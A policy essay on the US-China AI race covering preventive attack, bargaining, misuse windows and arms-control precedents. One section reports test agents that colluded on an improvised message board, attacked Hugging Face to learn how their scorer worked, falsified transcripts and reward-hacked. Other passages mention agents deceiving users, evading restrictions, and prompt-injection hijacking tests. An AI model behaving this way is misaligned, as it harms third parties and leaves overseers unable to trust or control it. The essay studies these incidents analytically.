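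The risk of nuclear war that Chinese leaders would accept to sabotage US AI development depends on how likely the sabotage is to work. As a rough illustration, suppose they considered US dominance 40 percent as bad as a nuclear war. If sabotage had a 50 percent chance of preventing that dominance, they would accept up to a 20 percent risk that it led to nuclear war. If it had only a 10 percent chance, they would accept up to a 4 percent risk. Sabotage that is unlikely to work is therefore a poor deterrent, but Chinese leaders also have less reason to attempt it.

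A large US lead could also undermine the arrangement. If Chinese leaders thought the US would soon use its compute lead to run more AI defenders than Chinese systems could overcome, they would have a reason to sabotage US projects early. This is another commitment problem, in which China expects to lose its deterrent.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead. These approaches conflict with deterrence by sabotage. Data centres that can survive an attack give a rival less reason to launch one, but they also make it harder to stop a country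 that is trying to dominate the world. Governments have to decide which danger is greater. At present, an attack based on mistaken fear seems easier to imagine than a successful bid for world dominance.

### Which lead is most dangerous

Researchers at RAND have studied when governments might attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging the danger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes RAND's four main variables:

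- how the balance of power is expected to change
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- how much it would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems

The first and third of these correspond roughly to *S* and *d* in Powell's condition. The second covers the possibility that an attack would fail or only delay the rival. The fourth includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands even if it never went to war.

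A steady gap gives the country that is behind little reason to attack now, since it can expect to be no weaker next year. In Powell's terms, *S* is zero. China has trailed the United States since at least 2023 without attacking US data centres. That fits this reasoning, but AI hasn't yet changed the military balance enough to make it a strong test.

A sudden widening of the gap is much more dangerous, particularly if it looks permanent. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. A gap of seven months could then grow into the equivalent of years, and the government that is behind might think it has only weeks to act.

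A government could attack because it expects the gap to widen, even if the gap never does. Clark reports that RAND considers an attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that being first will bring a lasting benefit. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty can make the danger seem more urgent, but it can also discourage leaders from taking great risks to prevent something that might never happen.

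Chinese leaders don't seem to hold these beliefs at present, judging by their decision to keep out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments complacent about misalignment. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that convincing governments that AI will be enormously powerful may make them more careful about safety but may also give them a reason to attack. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese leaders can take him to be describing what would happen to China if it lost.

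### An attack by the leader

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's report on three scenarios for preventive military action, concludes that countries are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, though it considers the probability of war low in absolute terms. Most of the debate, by contrast, is about China attacking because it is behind.

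One reason could be that a laggard would have to act on a forecast, risking war with a nuclear power over a technology that might disappoint. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might be able to use it to make an attack less destructive. Under Powell's condition, a leader that expected its chance of winning to fall by 40 percentage points when its rival caught up would not have reason to attack if war would destroy 90 percent of the prize, but it would if AI reduced that share to 20 percent.

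This makes both a closing gap and a widening one dangerous. If the United States built a decisive system seven months before China, it would have seven months to decide whether to let China build one too. A 24-month lead would delay that decision, but it would also give the United States more time to develop the means to attack safely. With a very short lead, the United States would hardly have a monopoly to defend.

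The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. That is some reassurance, but one case can't show what another government would do, and early atomic bombs could not have disarmed the Soviet Union with little harm to the United States. Some supporters of a long lead think that superintelligence could disarm China with little harm to the United States.

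### Why a close race could also lead to war

Two evenly matched countries may fight if attacking first is a large enough advantage. Powell's framework covers this case too. Suppose each country's chance of winning is 50 percent on average, but rises by *f* if it attacks first and falls by *f* if its rival does. No peaceful division can then satisfy both if:

2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, *f* has to be more than 12.5 percentage points. Each country would then have a more than 62.5 percent chance of winning if it struck first and a less than 37.5 percent chance if it were attacked first. AI that could disable an enemy's communications in a surprise cyberattack might create an advantage of that size even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

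A close race may also make it hard for both governments to tell which of them is stronger. They can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and tests of those capabilities are often unreliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. A cyberattack could add to the confusion if one country entered a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

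Parity makes a preventive attack less likely only if both countries expect to stay level. If self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few weeks into an enormous one, both would know that parity could end at any moment, and both would still fear being left behind.

These dangers could come together in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Export controls might add to the risk by removing one reason for China not to invade, though that alone wouldn't be enough reason to invade. China would lose less from a war that destroyed the factories if it already couldn't buy Taiwan's best chips, while the United States would lose much of its supply.

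The risk of war therefore depends less on the length of the lead than on how quickly it is changing, how lasting the change looks and how well nuclear deterrence holds. Widening the lead by several months through slow, predictable measures probably adds little to that risk. A secret US programme that suddenly appeared close to superintelligence would add much more, even if it had started with the same lead.

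### What the winner could do with its power

A country that won the AI race without a war might still do catastrophic harm. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or join a coup. Robots controlled by a single leader would do neither. AI could also monitor everyone for signs of dissent, and a technologically dominant country could impose its will abroad.

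He applies this mainly to the Chinese Communist Party, citing its internment of Uyghurs, its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong, its censorship and its claim to Taiwan. He believes that if China won the race, it could enforce the Party's version of the truth indefinitely. He hopes that constitutional government would prevent similar abuses in the United States.

Rendall and colleagues answer, citing *The Manhattan Trap*, that a US monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. The same robots and surveillance would let an American president govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Elections and courts offer protection that China lacks, but only if people accept election results and obey court rulings. A president who controlled an AI-run army might be able to ignore a ruling that human officers would have enforced.

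A well-aligned system could make this danger worse. An AI that reliably did whatever its owner wanted would be safe from the owner's point of view, but it would also be an ideal tool for a coup. Spending the extra months of a long lead on alignment research would therefore not by itself prevent abuse of dominance. Governments and companies would also have to decide whose orders the system should refuse and who could check that it did.

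The winner could instead be a company, or a few people inside one. Competition offers some protection, since the best US model has typically held first place for only about seven weeks. But if AI research sped up ninefold, seven weeks would bring more than a year of progress at today's pace. In that time, a company might gain a decisive advantage over its own government, or a few employees with access to the most capable model might use it in secret.

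Policies to strengthen the US position could remove this protection. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If such a programme combined the leading companies, it would end the domestic race that makes it hard for any of them to slow down, but it would also put the country's most powerful AI under a single chain of command. A long lead over China would then leave no rival, foreign or domestic, able to resist those in command.

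The danger of Chinese dominance is a good reason for the United States not to fall far behind, but it doesn't necessarily justify getting as far ahead as possible. If the two countries were roughly equal, neither could easily dominate the other. Aschenbrenner's fears about the Chinese government are a much stronger argument for a large American lead if parity can't last and one country is bound to win, because the choice would then be between an American winner and a Chinese one.

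A US lead also offers limited protection to people in China. Their government doesn't need the world's best AI to watch them, and models seven months behind the frontier may be good enough. A longer lead could reduce China's power over other countries without loosening the Party's control at home, unless the United States used its advantage to force political change. Chinese leaders would see that as a threat to their survival and might attack to prevent it.

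## Which dangers depend on which country is ahead

Which country leads matters a great deal if the danger is that a government uses AI to entrench itself. Many critics of the race say that losing control of a misaligned system would endanger everyone, no matter who built it. The risk of misuse depends on who can get hold of a dangerous model.

### Whether misalignment depends on nationality

The argument that misalignment is equally dangerous in either country assumes that developers in both use similar methods and that none of them can reliably check whether a powerful system is aligned. If both assumptions hold, a system with a 30 percent chance of escaping human control in San Francisco would have the same chance in Beijing.

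The second assumption matters because a reliable test for misalignment would make a developer's caution important. A careful company would hold back a system that failed the test, while a careless one might release it anyway. Without such a test, either company could deploy a misaligned system that seemed fine. Extra time for safety research could still lower the risk in either country, but the developer's nationality would make no difference by itself.

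US and Chinese companies train their models in similar ways. Both rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and Chinese companies also train on the answers of US models. Some of the failures are similar too. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by Irregular, an AI security firm. The model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which its instructions forbade. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was also one of the main causes of the most serious incident at a US company in 2026.

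### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised on an internal server that supplied software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

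Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, though they recognised that it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, and all of these falsifications were small trials of the technique.

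OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so none of this could have improved the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training, which rewarded agents for cheating in increasingly elaborate ways. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

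OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In late May, a team there noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's own alarms didn't lead it to the attackers until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on other signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

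The United States was several months ahead of China at the time, but its lead prevented none of this. The leading country also encounters each new kind of failure first, so it can't learn from others' experience. Chinese developers can now read METR's report and isolate their agents better before they have models that could do the same.

But the incident is weaker evidence about how much worse things could get. The agents were cheating on a test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. METR did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model involved and had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. Still, The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out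 of test environments or faked results.

The attack also doesn't prove that US companies are less careful than Chinese ones. In September, according to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents powered by Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control. That could be because Chinese companies supervise their agents better, have less capable models or disclose less. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts, and no Chinese company is known to have allowed anything similar.

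### How safety practices compare

US companies generally publish more about safety than Chinese companies do. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and few leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. Chinese companies may be starting to disclose more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published its model's scores on two hacking tests and let selected security firms examine the model for two weeks before it released the weights.

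Published policies don't guarantee safe behaviour. OpenAI had a detailed policy on dangerous capabilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Five months before that, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

In independent tests of Chinese models, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the hacking tasks, and a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show how much more often those models would have refused.

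These results are mostly about misuse. They are a weak measure of whether developers can control their models, because a model may help hackers simply because it follows instructions, and one that refuses them may still deceive its developer. Hijacking tests come closer to measuring control. Testers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and try to make it work for someone else. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than US closed models. This is some evidence of better US engineering, though the tests cover attacks by outsiders rather than a model's own aims.

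China regulates AI products more directly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But officials are mainly concerned with political and other prohibited content, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese company could therefore run an internal experiment like OpenAI's without the assessment or registration.

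The Communist Party's determination to stay in power could reduce or increase the risk of losing control of an AI system. A party that tolerates no rival might act quickly against a system that seemed to be escaping control, and it could order every company to stop. But employees and local officials might hide early warning signs, because the state has often punished people who reported real problems.

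Companies that are behind also have a strong reason to release models quickly, since a model that trails the best by months soon loses its appeal. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, while Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, but Anthropic could wait because it was well ahead. If Chinese companies led, they might be able to wait while US companies rushed to catch up, so some of the difference in caution may come from each country's position in the race.

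### How much safer the leader would have to be

Suppose a US system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a Chinese system would have a 30 percent chance, and both countries eventually build one. If neither system affects the danger from the other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44 percent, whichever country builds its system first.

The order matters only if a safe first system can prevent the second or protect people from it. If it has a 50 percent chance of doing so, the total risk is 32 percent when the United States is first and 37 percent when China is. The difference can be written as:

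*q*(*p*_China − *p*_US)

Here *q* is the chance that the first system provides protection, and each *p* is the risk from one country's system. In the example, the difference is 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points.

The United States is already ahead, so a longer lead can reduce these dangers only by making China less likely to overtake it. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a longer lead cuts the chance of being overtaken from 20 to 10 percent.

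| Risk from US system | Risk from Chinese system | Chance of protection (*q*) | Benefit if the US is first | Benefit of the longer lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Any | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 36 points | 3.6 points |

In the second row, the longer lead cuts the total risk from 33 to 32.5 percent. But if the United States gained that lead by hurrying, and hurrying raised the risk from its own system from 20 to 21 percent, the total would be about 33.3 percent, slightly higher than without the longer lead. In the last row, hurrying would have to add about four points to the risk from the US system to cancel the benefit. Slowing China down avoids this problem because it doesn't require US developers to take more risks.

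Nobody has measured these probabilities, but a difference as large as 20 versus 60 percent is hard to defend on current evidence. Both countries use similar training methods, models from both cheat on tests, and the worst known escape happened at a leading US company. A smaller difference in favour of US companies is plausible, given the hijacking tests and the access outside investigators have had. That would be a good reason to keep China from overtaking the United States, but not to speed up.

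### How long defenders have

The lead matters more directly for misuse, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and their developers can't monitor or ban users, as AISI points out. The time defenders have to prepare therefore ends when an open-weight model catches up with the best closed ones.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, shows how short that time can be. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as an improvement on earlier models, particularly in multi-step attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn software flaws into the parts of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the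 model to everyone.

On 14 August, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Judging by that test, defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model that was nearly as good.

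Other tests give different answers:

- **Occasional success.** Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That was less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.
- **Reliable success.** The two best closed models completed the same attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 was nowhere near that.
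- **The current frontier.** GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

Attackers may not need a reliable model if they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 65 percent. Repeated attempts were easier in the simulated network than they would be in reality, because it had no active defenders and failed attempts carried no penalty. But some attacks are already cheap. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

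Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the US government's testers also consider GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems. The lag seems to be shorter in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best US models from February on cyber tasks, but its overall ability only roughly matched that of GPT-5.2, from December.

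In the earlier example, the lead grew from seven to 13 months whether China was delayed by six months or the United States sped up by six. Either way, defenders would gain six months if China released its model as soon as it was ready. A faster United States could therefore help defenders prevent misuse, even though it would leave less time to prevent loss of control.

The gain would be smaller if faster US progress also sped up China, and the public would then get the dangerous model sooner. The extra time is also useful only if defenders get early access to the closed model and its developer keeps criminals and spies away from it.

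The time needed depends on what is being protected. Five months may be enough to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and factories. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, could take even longer.

Whether a company publishes a model's weights matters more here than which country built the model. If a US company released the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, defenders would immediately lose their advantage. They would keep it longer if a Chinese company kept its weights private, even though the US lead would stay the same. Zhipu's two-week delay gave defenders about 10 percent more time.

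Better built-in safeguards would help less, because altering a model can weaken them. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, weakening its refusals while leaving it able to do most of its normal work.

### Why believing oneself safer can be dangerous

Governments and companies may race partly because they think their rivals would be more reckless. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models this with two countries that can each deploy human-level AI. The first to deploy it wins everything, but if the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same damage.

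Let *V* be the value of the AI to the winner, *I* the cost of building it, π the chance that it is aligned, and *D* the damage to each country if it isn't. The country that deploys first can expect:

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

The country that goes second can expect −(1 − π)*D*. The expected damage is the same for both countries, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between going first and going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

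If *I* is 10 and π is 50 percent, a country would rather go first whenever *V* is above 20. But if *D* is 100, deploying has positive expected value only when *V* is above 120. When *V* is between 20 and 120, each country rushes to deploy an AI that it expects will do it more harm than good. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it grows as *D* rises.

This result depends on each country assuming that if it waits, its rival will deploy. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries can pause, and a greater fear of catastrophe does make them more careful. Tan accepts that a leader could also be cautious if it could verify that its rival would not be ready for a long time. A long lead that both sides can see may therefore be safer than one the leader only suspects it has. But if the laggard learned that the leader was about to finish, it might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

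The incentive to race becomes stronger if a country thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Let π_self be its estimate for its own AI and π_rival its estimate for the other. Going first is then better than going second by:

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last part the saviour premium, which is the harm the country expects to prevent by deploying its own AI before the rival can deploy a more dangerous one. In the table, *I* is still 10, and a country puts its own chance of success at 55 percent and its rival's at 50 percent.

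| Damage (*D*) | Saviour premium | Value above which going first beats going second | Value above which deploying has a positive expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 182 |
| 400 | 20 | Any value | 345 |

When *D* is 200, the country would deploy an AI worth almost nothing to it, only to stop its rival from deploying one first. In this model, the people who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race, if they also think they would build AI more safely than their rival.

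Both countries can believe this, although at least one must be wrong. If each puts its own chance at 55 percent and the other's at 50, each has a premium of 20 when *D* is 400, even if their systems are equally dangerous. As evidence for their view, US officials could cite the Chinese models that help hackers, and Chinese officials could cite the attack on Hugging Face. US companies think this way about one another too. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all justified competing by arguing that their own company would develop AI more responsibly than someone else would.

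The belief isn't always a mistake. If a country really is safer, and its rival really would deploy otherwise, going first cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 50 to 45 percent. But hurrying can easily cancel that advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after *t* months of safety research is:

π = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.05 a month, 16 months of research give a 55 percent chance of alignment and 14 months give 50 percent. A country that cut its research from 16 months to 14 to deploy before a less careful rival would be no safer than that rival. If the rival could still deploy its own system afterwards, going first would not prevent the danger from that system either.

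Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The pauses at US companies after the Hugging Face attack are some evidence against this, although they were short and President Trump still opposed slowing down. Independent tests that both governments trusted might do more to weaken the saviour premium. If they accepted the same safety estimates, at most one could consider itself the safer builder, and the other would lose a reason to hurry.

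## Whether limits are easier to negotiate from a wide or a narrow gap

If China agreed to slow down too, the United States could take time for safety work without using up its lead, and the slowdown could last for years instead of months. People who want such an agreement disagree about when it would be easiest to reach. Some think governments accept limits when neither can count on winning. Others think the United States would have a better chance of reaching an agreement if it were well ahead.

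### The case for negotiating near parity

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that if China had caught up with the US in AI, both countries had more reason to stop racing, though they doubted that it really had. They were responding to r1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The release alarmed Washington and led many Americans to conclude that their country had to race harder.

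In one thought experiment, the winner of a 10-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the rival has all ten miles to go. If both runners start at the same line, they should agree to cancel the race, because neither can be confident of surviving it.

Goldstein and Salib also consider races with momentum, in which each extra step of lead is worth more than the one before. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 percent better than its rival's might gain an extra 5 percent of the world's output, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. The second five points of lead would be worth three times as much as the first. A country that is already ahead has a strong reason to keep going, whereas a country that is level with its rival gains little from a small step that the rival can match.

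This differs from the contest models, in which rivals try hardest when they are close, because those models involve a different kind of prize. Extra effort near parity is worth least when the prize grows with the size of the lead, but most when the prize goes to whoever crosses a threshold first. AI that improves itself could create such a threshold, because the first country to build it might turn a lead of weeks into one of years. Restraint would then be unlikely near parity, unless both countries feared losing enough to call off the race.

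Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory, with a chief executive from each country and equal shares of profits and control. If it had the world's best models, both countries would get new capabilities at the same time, and they would need to watch each other's remaining projects less closely. The laboratory might keep either country from dominating the other, but it would not by itself slow AI development or make the models safer.

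### The case for negotiating from ahead

Anthropic expects talks with China to be most productive if the United States has a large advantage. In its scenario with a lead of 12 to 24 months, Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

A long lead also makes it safer to be the first to accept limits. A country 12 months ahead could pause development for three months to show it was serious about limits, and would still be nine months ahead if its rival kept going. A country only one month ahead would risk losing its lead if it paused for that long.

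It is less clear what the United States would offer in return for Chinese limits. Chinese companies want chips most, but selling them would shrink the lead that gives Washington its leverage, and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. Safety methods or access to US models for medicine and science would be smaller concessions, though China might not value them enough to give up its own AI programme.

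A country with a comfortable lead may also see no need for a deal, and a government that relies on its lead for protection will be reluctant to limit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said in November 2026 that US companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

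China, as the laggard, has its own reason to object to a freeze. If both countries stopped today, it would stay about seven months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. A common ceiling would avoid this. If both countries agreed to stop at the level the United States is due to reach in month 24, China would catch up in month 31. But the United States would then have reason to object, because it would give up its whole lead.

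In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner put less weight on the size of the gap. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, even if it stays behind. They want the United States to keep competing while reassuring Beijing that it won't use AI to threaten the Communist Party's rule. They think that without this reassurance, Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety, combine their AI companies into one national champion or even go to war. But Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing while describing its lead as a way to defeat authoritarian government.

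### What each side would accept

A simple bargaining model, like the one used earlier for war, helps compare these arguments. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points and the winner of a race takes them all. The race also has a 15 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Two evenly matched countries can each expect 42.5 points from racing. If one has a 95 percent chance of beating the other, it can expect about 81 points and its rival about four.

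Racing wastes 15 points on average in both cases, so some division of the benefits would always leave both countries better off than racing would. Evenly matched countries could agree on equal shares, but a leader with a 95 percent chance of winning would insist on at least 81 points.

Goldstein and Salib also assume that the countries are averse to risk. Suppose each country values a guaranteed 25 points as much as an even chance of 100 points or nothing. The table gives the smallest share each would then accept instead of racing.

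| Attitude to risk | Gap | Leader's minimum | Laggard's minimum | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 42.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Neutral | Wide | 80.8 | 4.3 | 15 |
| Averse | None | 18.1 | 18.1 | 63.9 |
| Averse | Wide | 65.2 | 0.2 | 34.6 |

Countries that dislike risk have much more room for a deal at parity than with a wide gap, because at parity each has a serious chance of losing everything. A wide gap makes an equal agreement unrealistic, but it still leaves a third of the benefits to bargain over, so an unequal agreement could suit both countries.

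Overconfidence can destroy this advantage of parity. If two evenly matched countries each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, and neither minds risk, each will demand 51 points, which they can't both have. Such mistakes are easy to make when the contest is close and both governments keep their best systems secret. A country that was plainly behind would find it harder to believe it was winning.

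The model also assumes that each country will honour the deal. A laggard that accepts four points has little protection if the leader later demands everything. China might therefore refuse an unequal agreement, even one better than losing the race, unless it could still defend itself or slow the United States down.

### Four negotiations over weapons

Governments have negotiated limits on weapons both when the gap between them was wide and when it was narrow. In the table, the figures for 1922 are the ships each navy could keep, those for 1946 and 1963 are total nuclear stockpiles, and those for 1972 are launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

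| Negotiation | United States | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 18 capital ships, about 500,000 tons | Japan: 10 capital ships, about 300,000 tons | Unequal limits until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | About 9 atomic bombs | Soviet Union: none | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | About 28,000 warheads | Soviet Union: about 4,200 warheads | Ban on all but underground tests |
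| SALT I, 1972 | 1,710 launchers | Soviet Union: 2,358 launchers | Five-year freeze on launchers |

The Baruch Plan is the clearest example of the laggard's objection. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but it would give up its own bombs only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed before any inspection system was set up. The American plan would have stopped Soviet scientists before they learned to build a bomb, while American scientists already knew how. The Soviet Union continued its work and tested its first bomb in 1949.

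The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a laggard will sometimes accept inferiority. It limited the largest warships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60, as American codebreakers knew it would from reading its diplomatic messages. In return, the United States scrapped ships it had already begun to build, which Japan could not have matched in a race, and promised not to fortify most of its bases in the western Pacific. This is the best historical evidence that a lead gives a country leverage in negotiations, though many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

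In 1963 the United States had nearly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so President Kennedy could safely take the first step. In June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty did not keep the Soviet Union behind, because it did not limit the number of weapons, and the Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled by 1975. The gap may also have mattered less to the agreement than the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments the previous October.

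The best evidence for the parity thesis is that the Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was far behind and accepted one after it had narrowed the gap. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and bombers, Moscow rejected President Johnson's proposal to freeze both countries' forces. By 1972 it had more missile launchers than the United States, and it agreed to freeze them in SALT I. Even then the two sides were only roughly equal, since the United States had more bombers and over twice as many warheads on its long-range forces. But verification had also become easier by 1972, because satellites could count missile silos reliably and neither country had to admit inspectors.

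### Why inspection often decides the matter

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a problem with monitoring leads countries to arm even when both would gain from a deal. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, they learn where a country is weak and what to attack. A deal is possible only if some form of monitoring can detect cheating without exposing those weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the naval and military competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dealings with Iraq after 1991.

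Their theory fits the four negotiations fairly well. Shipyards took years to build battleships and could hardly hide them. Instruments in other countries could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake was harder. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, Moscow offered at most three, and the treaty did not cover underground tests. SALT I limited silos, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Both countries then added thousands of warheads.

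Four cases are too few to show how much the gap matters. Three negotiations began from a wide gap, and two of them led to agreements. The only one near parity also led to an agreement, so one different outcome would change the pattern. The cases are also all famous negotiations, and governments that expected to fail may never have opened talks. Rough parity didn't guarantee success later in the Cold War, since the US Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979. The cases better support a narrower claim, that countries mostly agree to limit things they can observe.

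### What governments could check in AI

Amodei's September 2026 essay lists several levels of coordination with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The levels in between include measures the two governments have discussed, such as warnings about incidents, and limits on training, which they have not discussed. The more an agreement would slow AI down, the more each government would need to know about the other's work.

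| Limit | What the other side could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons made with AI | Whether public models refuse dangerous requests | A secret state laboratory using its own model |
| Warnings about incidents | Whether each warning is accurate | Incidents that nobody reports |
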